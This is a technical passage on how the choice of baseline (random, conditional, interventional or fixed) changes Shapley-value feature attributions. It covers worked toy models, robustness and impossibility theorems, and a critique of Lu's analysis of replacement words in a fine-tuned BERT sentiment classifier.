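f(x1, x2) = x1 + 10·x1(1 − x2)

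Like f = x1, the model returns 0 at (0,0) and (0,1), and 1 at (1,1). At (1,0) it returns 11 where f returns 1, but the data contain no such input, so no test on real cases could distinguish the two models.

To explain the input (1,1), start with what the baselines share: v(∅) = 0.5 and v(1,2) = 1. Under the random baseline, revealing x1 = 1 leaves x2 at 0 half the time, so v(1) is the average of 11 and 1, which is 6. Revealing x2 = 1 gives v(2) = 0.5. Then

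φ1 = ½[(6 − 0.5) + (1 − 0.5)] = 3

φ2 = ½[(0.5 − 0.5) + (1 − 6)] = −2.5

Under the conditional baseline, either feature reveals the other, so v(1) = v(2) = 1 and both features get 0.25.

Both pairs add up to 0.5, but the random pair would badly mislead most readers. They would conclude that x2 = 1 counted heavily against this case, even though everyone in the data with x1 = 1 also has x2 = 1. The random pair does describe the program accurately, since overwriting x2 with 0 would raise the output from 1 to 11.

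With any constant c in place of 10, the random baseline gives ½ + c/4 to x1 and −c/4 to x2, while the conditional attributions stay the same.

| c | Output at the impossible input (1,0) | Random baseline | Conditional baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | (3, −2.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| 0 | 1 | (0.5, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| −1 | 0 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| −2 | −1 | (0, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |

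With c = −1 the model is logical AND, and the baselines happen to agree. With c = −2 the random baseline gives all of the attribution to x2 and none to x1, even though the model agrees with f = x1 on every real case. As the table shows, a developer who controls c can produce any pair of attributions that adds up to ½. Frye and colleagues used the same freedom to hide a model's use of sex.

Rozenfeld acknowledges the problem of impossible inputs, such as a child under 16 who holds a driving licence, but regards it as a practical problem caused by sparse data or a model that extrapolates badly. On this view, analysts can often fix it at least partly, even when some combinations are impossible. More data of the same kind wouldn't help here, because every new row would again be (0,0) or (1,1), and neither gives any information about c. A fix would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a training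 method that discourages wild outputs in regions without data.

Causal knowledge helps only in some cases. If X1 causes X2, setting x1 to 1 also sets x2 to 1, so the model never receives (1,0) and the interventional attributions are (0.5, 0). If X2 causes X1, x2 can still be 0 when x1 is set to 1, and the attributions are (2.75, −2.25). If X1 and X2 share a cause, the attributions match the random result, (3, −2.5). In the latter two cases, a real intervention would produce the input (1,0), but the model's output there is still a guess, untested by any data.

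### Measuring the gap between two baselines

The linearity property gives a single identity that covers all of these comparisons. If v_a and v_b are the value functions for two baselines, then for every feature

φ_i(v_a) − φ_i(v_b) = φ_i(v_a − v_b)

The gap between two explanations is itself a Shapley value, for a game in which the value of each coalition S is d(S), the difference between the two value functions. With two features and baselines that agree on v(∅), the gap is ½[d(1) − d(2)] for x1 and the negative of that for x2. For f = x1 with ρ = 0.8, switching from the random to the conditional baseline gives d(1) = 0 and d(2) = 0.8, which moves 0.4 from x1 to x2. For the model with the added term, d(1) = −5 and d(2) = 0.5, which moves 2.75 from x1 to x2. Of that, 2.5 comes from the coalition containing only x1, where the model is evaluated at (1,0).

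Linearity holds for the conditional baseline as long as all the explanations cover the same features. Sundararajan and Najmi give an example in which it appears to fail because the features change. One model is y², another is x, and the input (5,5) is the only record with a 5 in either column. When they explain each model using only its own feature, y gets about 22.5 and x gets about 4. When they explain the sum of the models using both features, each feature gets about 13.25. If both features are also used to explain the separate models, each feature gets about 11.25 for y² and about 2 for x, which add up to the 13.25 it gets for the sum.

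It also bounds how far attributions can differ between two baselines. Let D be the largest absolute value of d(S) over all coalitions. Adding a feature to a coalition changes d by at most 2D, because d always lies between −D and D. The difference between a feature's two attributions is an average of such changes, so it can't exceed 2D in absolute value.

The random, conditional and interventional baselines all give the average prediction for the empty coalition and the actual prediction for the full set, so d is zero for both. The gaps therefore add up to zero over the features, so switching between these baselines only redistributes credit. The limit also tightens to (2 − 2/n)D for n features, which equals D for two features and approaches 2D as n grows. Switching to a fixed reference can change the total as well, as it did in the moving-company table.

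A similar rule applies to rankings. The difference φ_i − φ_j is a weighted average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) over the coalitions S that contain neither feature, so changing the baseline changes this difference by at most 2D. If income leads savings by more than 2D under one baseline, it stays ahead under the other.

The same reasoning applies to estimation error. Let v_a be the true conditional value function and v_b an estimate of it. If the estimate is within 0.01 for every coalition, every attribution is within 0.02 of its true value. D is hard to determine because there are usually too many coalitions to check them all, and the largest difference found in a sample is only a lower bound on D. We also can't tell from the bound which of the two baselines is right.

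A small gap in the attributions doesn't show that the value functions agree, either. One example is the model f = x1 + x2 + 2x1x2 at the input (1,1), where the features are normal with a correlation of 0.8. Michiels and colleagues study this family of models, and their formula gives each feature a conditional attribution of 1.2, the same as the random baseline gives. But with one feature present, the expected output is 1 under the random baseline and 3.4 under the conditional baseline. This difference of 2.4 is the same for both features, so it cancels in the attributions. Michiels and colleagues' method splits the conditional attribution of 1.2 into a direct part of zero and a dependence part of 1.2.

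### Checking Lu's linear example

The same cancellation affects an example in the appendix to Lu's paper. The example is meant to show that both the random and the conditional baseline mislead even on a linear model, f = x1 + x2. The two features are again always equal, and each is 1 with probability ½. Lu argues that the features should count as equally informative, then reports that the random baseline gives them unequal values, x1 − ½ and x2 − ½.

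Under the random baseline, the two features get unequal attributions only if x1 and x2 differ, which never happens in this data. Both features get ½ at (1,1) and −½ at (0,0). The conditional baseline gives the same numbers. At (1,1), revealing either feature first raises the expected output from 1 to 2 under the conditional baseline and from 1 to 1.5 under the random one. This difference is the same for both features, so it cancels when the Shapley value averages over the two orders in which they can be revealed. The two baselines therefore agree on every input that can occur, and both meet Lu's requirement.

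Lu's evidence against the conditional baseline comes from the impossible input (1,0), where the paper prints attributions of 3/2 and −1/2. These add up to 1. The prediction at (1,0) is 1 and the average prediction is also 1, so efficiency requires a total of 0. The printed numbers come out if v(∅) is mistakenly set to 0. With the correct value of 1, and with v(1) = 2 and v(2) = 0, the calculation is

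φ1 = ½[(2 − 1) + (1 − 0)] = 1

φ2 = ½[(0 − 1) + (1 − 2)] = −1

The random baseline gives ½ and −½ at the same input. The baselines disagree there, but that input never occurs in the data, and both results satisfy efficiency. The corrected example therefore gives no reason to reject either baseline. The linear model f = x1, as in Janzing and colleagues' version, does separate them on inputs that occur. The mistake doesn't affect Lu's analysis of language models, which rests on separate evidence.

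## What theorems establish about every baseline

The small models above show how far a baseline can change an explanation, but not how typical such cases are. Theorems cover whole classes of models. Several are relevant to the choice of baseline, and another seems relevant but is not.

### A uniqueness theorem that takes the reference as given

Shapley's four properties lead to a single formula when each player is either in or out. Features such as income take a range of values, and in that setting infinitely many methods have all four properties. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add two more:

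- Affine scale invariance: changing a feature's units or zero point, for instance from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves the attributions unchanged.
- Demand monotonicity: if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution.

Shapley values with a fixed reference, called Baseline Shapley, are provably the only attributions with all six properties, under minor technical conditions.

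The proof uses a result from economics about sharing the cost of a service among people who demand different amounts of it. Friedman and Moulin showed in 1999 that only one cost-sharing rule has the six properties. Their result assumes that demand starts at zero and that the cost never falls as demand rises, so Sundararajan and Najmi convert the explanation problem to fit. They shift and flip each feature so that the reference is zero and the input is non-negative, which scale invariance allows. Then they write the model as the difference between two functions that never decrease, by adding a steep enough upward slope and subtracting it again. By linearity, the attributions are the difference between the two functions' cost shares, and Friedman and Moulin's result allows only one set of shares for each function.

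The result depends on demand monotonicity. If we replace it with proportionality, the only method left is Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the reference to the input. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the reference is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. For f = (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5,1), with reference (0,0), Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the feature values.

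The theorem determines the formula but not the reference, because the formula takes the reference as an input, along with the model and the case to explain. The theorem holds whether the reference is zeros, averages or a mask token. In the moving-company example, the two fixed references gave different attributions, and both sets are correct outputs of the one method the theorem allows.

The other baselines can lose some of the six properties. The random baseline keeps the dummy property, linearity and demand monotonicity, because averaging over many references preserves them. It keeps symmetry between two features only if the data are also symmetric in them. For example, suppose f = x1 + x2 and each feature is independently 1 or 2. If x1 is 2 in 90% of records and x2 is 2 in 10%, the attributions at (2,2) are 0.1 for x1 and 0.9 for x2.

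The conditional baseline can also violate demand monotonicity. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model f = 100x1 + x2 and three equally likely inputs, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). x2 gets about +16.1 at (1,0) but about −7.9 at (1,1), even though raising x2 raises the output. This happens because x2 = 0 occurs only when x1 = 1, so knowing that x2 = 0 guarantees the 100 that x1 adds to the output. A reader who took the attributions at face value would conclude that the model penalises x2.

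These failures come from the data distribution, not from conditioning alone. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that for any input and reference, we can construct a distribution under which the conditional baseline comes as close as we like to the fixed one. One way is to make the features independent and have each take its reference value almost always and the input's value otherwise.

### How much a small change in the input can matter

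If an applicant's income changes by $100, we want her explanation to barely change. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) work out when each baseline guarantees this. They assume that we can calculate v(S) exactly and that the model is Lipschitz continuous, which means there is a constant L such that moving the input any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance.

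Suppose only income is present. With a random baseline, the model combines the old and new incomes with the same set of ages and savings balances. For each age and balance, the two outputs differ by at most L times the change in income, so their averages do too. The same holds for a fixed reference, which uses only one age and one balance. Under both baselines, v(S) therefore keeps the model's constant L.

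With a conditional baseline, changing the income also changes which ages and savings the model sees. Bounding that second effect takes two more constants:

- B is a limit on the size of the output, so f(x) always lies between −B and B. For a model that outputs a probability, B = 1 is enough.
- M is a limit on how fast the distribution of the absent features shifts as the present ones change. Lin and colleagues measure the shift by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

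Outputs span a range of at most 2B, so a shift of size t in the distribution moves the average output by at most 2Bt. If a finite M exists, t is at most M times the change in the present features. The two effects add up:

- Fixed or random baseline: change in v(S) ≤ L × change in x_S
- Conditional baseline: change in v(S) ≤ (L + 2BM) × change in x_S

A finite M does not exist for all data, so its existence is an extra assumption. When the features are independent, M is 0 and the two bounds are equal. For normally distributed features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M based on the correlations. For two standardised features with correlation ρ, it reduces to M = ½√(2ρ/(1 − ρ²)), which is about 1.05 when ρ is 0.8 and about 5 when ρ is 0.99.

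As in the earlier bound on the gap between two baselines, each attribution changes by at most twice the largest change in v(S) across all S. With n features, the straight-line distance between the old and new lists of attributions is therefore at most 2√n times that change.

### How much a change in the model can matter

Lin and colleagues also hold the input fixed and compare two models, f and f′. Under the conditional baseline, v(S) changes by at most the largest difference between f and f′ on inputs that can occur in the data. Under a fixed or random baseline, the limit is the largest difference on all inputs, including those that cannot occur in the data. Multiplying either limit by the same factor of 2√n gives a limit on the change in the attributions.

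They derive both limits from a more general one. Choose any region of inputs, and let Q be the share of filled-in inputs that fall inside it. If the two models differ by at most g inside the region, then

change in v(S) ≤ gQ + 2B(1 − Q)

When few filled-in inputs fall where the models agree, Q is close to 0 and the limit approaches 2B, which we already knew. Lin and colleagues connect this weakness to work by Slack and colleagues, who got misleading explanations from SHAP by using models that behave normally on real data and differently elsewhere. The same weakness kept the random baseline from revealing the use of sex in Frye and colleagues' retrained network.

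The earlier models f = x1 and f′ = x1 + 10x1(1 − x2) agree on every input that occurs, so the conditional limit is 0 and their conditional attributions are identical. They differ by 10 at the impossible input (1,0), so the limit for the random baseline is 2√2 × 10, or about 28. The actual attributions for that baseline move from (0.5, 0) to (3, −2.5), a distance of about 3.5.

### A trade-off between guarantees

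The conditional baseline has a weaker guarantee than the random baseline or a fixed reference when the input changes, but a stronger one when the model changes. Someone worried that a developer might tamper with the model's behaviour on inputs outside the data distribution would therefore prefer the conditional baseline, while someone worried about noisy inputs would prefer one of the other two.

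Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in a synthetic test with four normally distributed features, the first two identical. When they added noise to the inputs of a logistic regression, the largest changes in attributions were bigger under the conditional baseline than under the other two. When they instead moved the model's coefficient of 5 from the first feature to its copy, the conditional attributions barely changed, while the others could change a lot. This advantage of the conditional baseline shrank as they lowered the correlation between the two features.

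However, L and L + 2BM are upper bounds, so comparing them doesn't tell us which baseline's attributions move more for a particular model. Consider f = x1 − x2 with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8. The random attributions are (x1, −x2). By the formulas in the previous section, the conditional ones are (0.6x1 − 0.4x2, 0.4x1 − 0.6x2). If both features rise by the same amount, the conditional attributions move only a fifth as far as the random ones, and no change to the input moves the conditional attributions further than the random ones. A linear model has no finite B, so the conditional guarantee doesn't apply here, but capping the output at a very large value would give a finite B and change almost nothing else.

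Lin and colleagues say the main limitation of their bounds is that they are conservative. In the synthetic test with two identical features, the theoretical limit for the conditional baseline was infinite, but the measured changes were modest. They attribute this to a loose inequality in their derivation, but total variation distance is also part of the problem. If x2 always equals x1, then x1 = 1 and x1 = 1.001 imply different values of x2, and the distance between the two conditional distributions of x2 is 1, the maximum, even though the values are almost the same. The model's output at (x1, x1) still changes by at most √2 × L times the change in x1, so v(S) is stable even though no finite M exists.

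Stability is also different from accuracy. A method that gave every feature zero in every case would be perfectly stable but useless. Changing how the model is trained, as well as changing the baseline, can make attributions more stable. On a wine-quality dataset, Lin and colleagues trained networks with a stronger penalty on large weights, which tends to lower L, and the attributions became more stable under all three baselines.

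### When attributions are no better than guessing

Suppose the refused applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would lower her risk score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, ask whether attributions can answer questions like this, about how a model behaves near one input. Their theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is complete, which is their word for efficiency.
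- The method is linear in a particular sense. If a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature must get the attribution that its own function would get alone.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain models with any given behaviour near the input and straight-line pieces further away. Moderately large neural networks qualify.

The baseline must also put some probability outside the neighbourhood in question, as it nearly always does.

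Bilodeau and colleagues frame the problem as a hypothesis test. The first hypothesis might be that extra income raises the predicted risk, and the second that it lowers the risk. The test uses only the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the first hypothesis. Its specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the first hypothesis among all models for which it is true. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of rejecting the first hypothesis among all models for which the second is true. They prove that specificity and sensitivity can't add up to more than 1, which a coin flip already achieves with ½ for each.

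Two models that use only income show why. Both predict a risk of 0.7 at incomes of $24,000 and $55,000. In model A, the risk falls to 0.6 at $30,000 and then climbs back, while in model B it rises to 0.8 at $30,000 and then falls back. With $55,000 as the baseline, an applicant earning $24,000 gets an income attribution of 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 from either model. Yet a $6,000 raise would lower her risk under A and increase it under B. Any test based on this attribution must treat the two models alike, because the attribution is zero for both. If the test rejects with probability p, its specificity is at most 1 − p and its sensitivity at most p. A random baseline doesn't help, because we can change the curves far from $24,000 so that the models' averages over the baseline distribution match too.

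This is a worst-case result. Every test fails on some models, but the theorem does not establish how often this happens with trained models. For a simple family of curves with a random coefficient, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the model's slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost all experiments. Simpler methods based on the model's behaviour near the input sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

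A weakness of the experiments on changing a decision is that Bilodeau and colleagues read a larger positive attribution as a sign that raising the feature raises the output. In a linear model, the random baseline gives β(x − μ), so a feature with a positive coefficient gets a negative attribution whenever its value is below average. If about half of the people are below average, this reading does no better than chance even on a linear model, where dividing the attribution by x − μ would recover β exactly. Bilodeau and colleagues reasonably defend the rule as consistent with published applications, but the experiments are then mostly evidence against a common way of reading attributions. The theorem is stronger here because it covers every possible reading.

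Their remedy is to define the task and then query the model directly. To test whether a model is sensitive to a feature, we can try random values of that feature within the range of interest and see whether the output changes. A model that ignores the feature never triggers a false alarm. Suppose L = 1 and we want to detect output changes of at least 0.01 when the feature moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, five queries detect a sensitive model about 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and they estimate roughly 20,000 for ten features. Assuming a known L doesn't make the comparison unfair, because the impossibility result holds under the same assumption.

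The theorem covers any complete and linear method, but SHAP with the conditional baseline, a common choice, is not always linear. It breaks linearity whenever it credits a feature that the model ignores. The part of the model that uses such a feature is zero, so linearity requires that the feature get no credit. Bilodeau and colleagues define SHAP with a random baseline, which includes a fixed reference as a special case. They expect a similar result for the conditional baseline but leave it to future work because it needs a different proof. If the features are independent, the conditional and random baselines coincide, and the theorem covers both.

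### An impossibility that comes from retraining

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, claim that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. This preprint by independent researchers uses all three words in its own way. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attributions do, stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it has no ties. (So "complete" here has nothing to do with efficiency.)

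When two features are highly correlated, such as income and debt-to-income ratio, one training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another an equally good model that relies mostly on the ratio. The two models rank the features in opposite orders, so no single ranking can agree with both. This four-line proof is valid, but it doesn't involve a baseline, and it applies to any importance score that can rank features in opposite orders for two models.

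The baseline does affect how much the scores differ. Suppose an outcome depends equally on two standard normal features, and compare the equally accurate models f = x1 and g = x2. Caraker and colleagues score a feature by, for example, its average absolute attribution. Under the random baseline, f gives x1 a score of 0.80 and x2 a score of 0 at any correlation, and g reverses them. Under the conditional baseline, f gives x1 and x2 scores of 0.58 and 0.32 at a correlation of 0.8, but 0.41 and 0.39 at 0.99. The order still flips between the two models, but at 0.99 the difference is probably too small for most readers to care about. If the features are identical, the conditional scores are tied, so the order doesn't flip.

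Caraker and colleagues extend their theorem to conditional attributions for two features with equal effects and matching positions in the causal graph. They show that swapping the two features in a model gives a second model with the opposite ranking whenever the first model's scores for them differ, even slightly.

Their experiments provide little evidence about the conditional baseline. To test whether a different baseline would help, they used the "interventional" mode of the SHAP software, which fills in absent features from background data and is almost certainly the same as the random baseline. They acknowledge that it doesn't exactly implement conditional attribution. Two of their tables also conflict. For a correlation of 0.9 and an effect difference of 0.2, one table reports that rankings flip 48% of the time and the other reports that they never flip. The preprint also describes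 Bilodeau and colleagues as proving that completeness and linearity can't coexist, but their paper proves that SHAP has both. The proof assistant Lean has checked the preprint's main theorems, but that check can't catch problems in the experiments or in the description of other work.

The preprint's practical advice is to average attributions over 25 or more retrained models. This deals with variation between models, but anyone who follows it still has to choose a baseline.

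### Where the proofs stop

None of these papers proves anything about the interventional baseline, but some of their arguments carry over. The bound for a changed input holds for any rule that draws absent features from a distribution that depends on the present ones, so it is again L + 2BM, where M now limits how fast the distribution under do( ) shifts. If no feature influences another, the interventional baseline equals the random one and the same results apply; otherwise, the results depend on the causal graph.

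| | Fixed | Random | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unused features always get zero | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Constant in the bound for a changed input | L | L | L + 2BM | L + 2BM, with its own M |
| Model behaviour off the data can matter | Yes | Yes | No | Depends on the causal graph |
| Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem applies | Yes | Yes | If features are independent | If no feature influences another |

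No theorem here ranks the random, conditional and interventional baselines for all tasks. No future theorem could do so either if the tasks include both sides of the earlier conflict over unused features. The bounds above limit how far attributions can move, but do not show how far they are from the correct values on a trained network.

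## Lu's error analysis: when the replacement itself sways the model

When a word is left out, its replacement may itself push the model towards a label. Lu proposes this as one reason why an attribution from a trained network can look wrong, derives a condition that a harmless replacement should meet, and uses it to correct the random and conditional baselines. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examines errors in existing implementations more broadly.

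Lu leaves the interventional baseline out of the analysis because the causal structure it needs is hard to obtain.

### Replacing the word "plot"

Lu fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, to label film reviews as positive or negative. It labels "plot is fun but confusing" as negative, so the attributions divide up the probability of that label. Take the point at which "is", "fun" and "but" are present and "plot" is about to be revealed. "Confusing" is still absent, so the conditional baseline has to fill two gaps. Lu gives two examples:

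| Sentence with a replacement | Score | Sentence with "plot" | Score | Contribution of "plot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| practice is fun but brief | 0.5147 | plot is fun but brief | 0.0347 | −0.4800 |
| script is fun but vague | 0.8203 | plot is fun but vague | 0.7113 | −0.1090 |

In both rows, revealing "plot" makes the negative label less likely, so "plot" appears to count against the prediction. Lu regards this as a mistake because "plot" should rank second among the words that support the prediction. Lu's explanation is that "practice" and "script" push this model towards "negative" more strongly than "plot" does.

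The word that replaces "confusing" affects the score even more. When "plot" is kept, changing "brief" to "vague" raises the score from 0.0347 to 0.7113. Each row uses the same replacement in both sentences, which keeps this effect out of the comparison. However, Lu's algorithm for the conditional baseline draws the later words separately for the two sentences. It could compare "plot is fun but vague" with "practice is fun but brief", which would give "plot" +0.1966.

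Averaging over many draws removes that kind of noise, but it doesn't help if the likely replacements score higher than "plot" on average, because the average contribution is then negative however many draws we take. Lu doesn't separate these two problems clearly. Lu suggests that larger samples could reduce the bias, but advises against them for the conditional baseline, arguing that the samples would start to ignore the links between words. More draws from a fixed conditional distribution would only estimate its average more precisely, though. The advice makes sense if the sampler takes the most likely words first and then moves on to ones that fit less well.

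In the extreme case, the replacement is the original word. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) studies a method that removes one word at a time and averages the classifier's output over BERT's suggestions for the gap. When "stepping" is removed from a review that calls a film "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT gives "stepping" a probability of 0.9793, leaving 0.0207 for all other words. Swapping a word can change the classifier's probability by at most 1, so the credit for "stepping", measured in probability, must lie between -0.0207 and 0.0207. Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's weights three times, and the credit stayed near zero each time. Shapley values are less affected, because many coalitions also leave out "stone", which makes "stepping" harder to guess.

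### How Lu chose the correct ranking

Calling −0.48 a mistake requires knowing the right answer. Lu takes the faithful order, from most to least supportive of "negative", to be "confusing", "plot", "but", "is", "fun". According to a footnote, NLP researchers proposed possible rankings, and Lu chose this one using the same kind of quantitative tests that the preprint later uses to score the baselines. The footnote doesn't give the number of rankings they proposed, but five words have only 120 possible orders, so Lu could have tested them all. A high score on those tests is some evidence for the ranking, but it doesn't provide independent knowledge of how the model works.

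The value −0.48 is also defensible if we want to compare "plot" with other words that could have stood there, because "plot" is less negative than "practice" under this model. Similarly, in the moving-company example, being male got no credit with the reference (1,0) because the reference was already male. Lu's complaint applies when the reader wants credit measured against a word that carries no information about the label. Many readers probably do, and the rest of the analysis is about how to define such a word.

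A single review can only show that the problem occurs. According to another footnote, Lu fine-tuned this version of the model to get this review right, so we can't tell from this example how often the problem arises.

### Information, interaction and influence

Lu's definitions start from pointwise mutual information, which measures how much a word x changes the probability of a label y when some other words z are already known. It can be written as

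I(y; x | z) = log [ p(y | x, z) / p(y | z) ]

We take logarithms to base 2, so a word that doubles the label's probability contributes 1 bit. Suppose a review has a 0.5 chance of being negative before we read any of it. The chance is still 0.5 if we know only that it contains "not", 0.2 if we know only that it contains "good", and 0.8 if we know that it contains "not good". On its own, "good" contributes log(0.2/0.5) = −1.32 bits towards "negative". Once we know about "not", "good" contributes log(0.8/0.5) = +0.68 bits, which is 2 bits more.

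Asymmetric interaction builds on this kind of change. For two groups of words A and B, the interaction from B to A is

a(B→A) = average over R of [ I(y; A | B, R) − I(y; A | R) ] − M(B)

R runs over every selection of the remaining words. M(B) is B's average interaction with other groups of words in the sentence, so subtracting it measures how far this pair's interaction is from that average. Lu draws each interaction as an arrow and defines a feature's influence as the sum of the interactions whose arrows point to it. For "fun" the sum is negative, which fits its place at the bottom of the ranking.

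The part in square brackets is the same in both directions. In the example, "not" contributes 0 bits on its own and log(0.8/0.2) = 2 bits once we know about "good", so the change is again 2 bits. In general, the bracket equals

log [ p(y | A, B, R) p(y | R) / ( p(y | A, R) p(y | B, R) ) ]

and swapping A and B leaves this unchanged. The asymmetry therefore comes entirely from M:

a(B→A) − a(A→B) = M(A) − M(B)

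So comparing the two arrows between "fun" and "confusing" only shows which word interacts more with the sentence in general, and adds nothing about how the two words affect each other.

An earlier paper, *Asymmetric feature interaction for interpreting model predictions* (Lu, Ma and Zhang, 2023), defined directed interaction from changes in Shapley-style marginal contributions, without this subtraction. For two single words, its formula gives the same value in both directions, for the reason just given. Yet its published scores for "might" and "not" in the review "you might not buy the ideas" are 0.0444 one way and 0.0149 the other. The difference must come from estimating the scores with a limited number of samples or from the software. The subtraction in the 2025 version does make the measure directional. The 2023 paper also compared several ways of sampling absent words and found none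 generally better.

Estimating p(y | "not", "good") from a classifier's outputs is also difficult in practice, because the classifier needs a full sentence and filling in the other words requires a baseline. Lu warns in a footnote of a similar problem with the symmetric interactions shown for comparison, which come from random sampling and may not be faithful because the random baseline is itself suboptimal.

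### Deriving the condition for a harmless replacement

Let x′ be the word that replaces the one we want to explain. Lu measures what x′ adds to the prediction as

I(y; x′) + Σ a(T′→T)

where T is any group of words that contains x′, and T′ is any group of other words. If this sum is far from zero, the prediction made without the original word leans towards or away from the label y. Lu calls this directional bias. A replacement that favours y makes a supportive word look less helpful than it is, or even harmful, as happened to "plot".

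The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Among the candidate replacements, look for the one that brings the absolute value of this sum closest to zero.
2. The triangle inequality says that the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. It is therefore enough to make |I(y; x′)| and the size of every interaction small.
3. Replace |I(y; x′)| with |p(y | x′) − p(y)|. The two differ in size, but both are zero in exactly the same case.
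4. The interactions vanish if every group that contains x′ is uninformative about y, whatever else we know.
5. One of those groups is x′ alone, so a completely uninformative replacement must satisfy p(y | x′) = p(y).

Lu's argument has two weak points before the conclusion. The first is that the sum in step 1 includes only arrows that point to x′. Lu leaves out the arrows from x′ to other words because a word with little influence should barely affect the others. That is reasonable for a weak replacement, but the analysis is about strong ones.

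The other weak point is in step 2. Lu's appendix drops the M term to keep only the items related to x′, but still writes the result as an upper limit. M can't be dropped without affecting that limit. In a three-word input made of "not", "good" and a meaningless third word, the third word doesn't interact with anything, so the first part of a("not"→third word) is zero. But M("not") includes the interaction between "not" and "good". Averaged over pairs of non-empty groups, as Lu's normalising constant implies, M("not") is 1 bit, so the arrow from "not" to the meaningless word is −1 bit, as is the arrow from "good". By this definition, a word that does nothing can have a negative influence, and it need not minimise the sum that the derivation is meant to minimise.

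Leaving M out from the start easily fixes this. A meaningless replacement then gives zero everywhere, and steps 3 to 5 follow. But without M the interactions are symmetric, so the condition p(y | x′) = p(y) doesn't depend on asymmetric interaction. The simpler idea that a stand-in for a missing word shouldn't carry information about the label is enough to justify it.

### A neutral word can still change the sentence

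Lu says the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the label is 1 if exactly one of two features is 1. If each feature is an independent fair coin flip, knowing x′ leaves the probability of either label at 50%, so p(y | x′) = p(y). But once we also know the other feature, x′ determines the label. A replacement could therefore meet the condition and still control the prediction.

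Language has similar cases. In the invented figures above, "not" meets the condition exactly, because the chance of a negative review stays at 0.5. But putting "not" before "good" raises that chance from 0.2 to 0.8. Checking x′ in combination with one other word would catch this, but some effects appear only when three or more words are combined. A complete check of a 20-word review would cover 524,288 selections of the other 19 words. Lu rightly claims only that the condition "potentially" minimises the interaction.

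### From neutral to maximum entropy

Using the condition directly would require an estimate of p(y). Lu avoids this by asking for a replacement that is uninformative about all the labels at once, meaning one that makes their probabilities as equal as possible. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, measures how equal the label probabilities p are. Dividing it by the logarithm of the number of labels gives a normalised entropy Ĥ between 0 and 1. With two labels, a 50/50 split gives 1 and a 95/5 split gives about 0.29.

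Maximum entropy matches p(y | x′) = p(y) only if the labels are equally common to begin with. Suppose 90% of a company's customer reviews are positive:

| Positive/negative, given the replacement | Effect on the chance of a negative review | Ĥ |
|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | None | 0.47 |
| 50/50 | Rises from 10% to 50% (+2.32 bits) | 1 |

The replacement in the first row meets the derivation's requirement exactly, yet its entropy is less than half the maximum. The second row's replacement makes a negative review five times as likely, yet it is ideal by Lu's criterion. The problem is small on datasets with balanced labels, but it could be severe for fraud detection or medical screening, where one label is rare.

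Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) avoid this by measuring neutrality differently in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They remove each feature at random with a set probability, count how often the model predicts each class, and compare these frequencies with the ones for intact inputs, using a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If a model predicts "positive" for 90% of intact reviews and 90% of damaged ones, its measured bias is zero. Replacements can also sway image models. In one of their examples, a classifier finds a brain tumour in a scan but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. Their measure describes a model's average tendency, though, so opposite errors on different inputs can cancel out.

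Entropy also has to be estimated, and Lu doesn't explain how to obtain p(y | x′). One option is to use the classifier's label probabilities for x′ alone, but these can be high for no good reason. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly deleted the least important word from an input as long as the model's prediction stayed the same, often leaving only one or two words. A reading-comprehension model answered "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was cut to "did". People who saw the shortened questions did much worse than people who saw the full ones.

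Feng and colleagues searched for inputs like this and used models that predate BERT, so their results don't show how badly a model would misjudge a typical replacement word. But they do show that a model can be confident about a word that contains almost no information, and this overconfidence would make Ĥ low for that word. Fine-tuning could help, since Feng and colleagues trained their models to be uncertain about shortened inputs and lost almost no accuracy. Another option is to count how often x′ appears with each label in the training data, but a word that appears only once would then have zero entropy, even though a single example is very little evidence.

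### What the reweighting does

The derivation describes how to choose a replacement. The algorithm, which Lu presents as a faster alternative, keeps whatever replacement the baseline draws and adjusts the prediction instead. For word i it repeats these steps many times:

1. Put the words of the review in a random order.
2. Keep the words that come before i, keep i itself, and replace the rest. Call the model's output f1.
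3. Replace i as well, with x′. Call the output f2.
4. Add f1 − Ĥ(x′) × f2 to a running total. Ordinary Shapley sampling would add f1 − f2.

The attribution is the total divided by the number of repetitions. If x′ pushes the model strongly towards one label, Ĥ is small and f2 contributes less.

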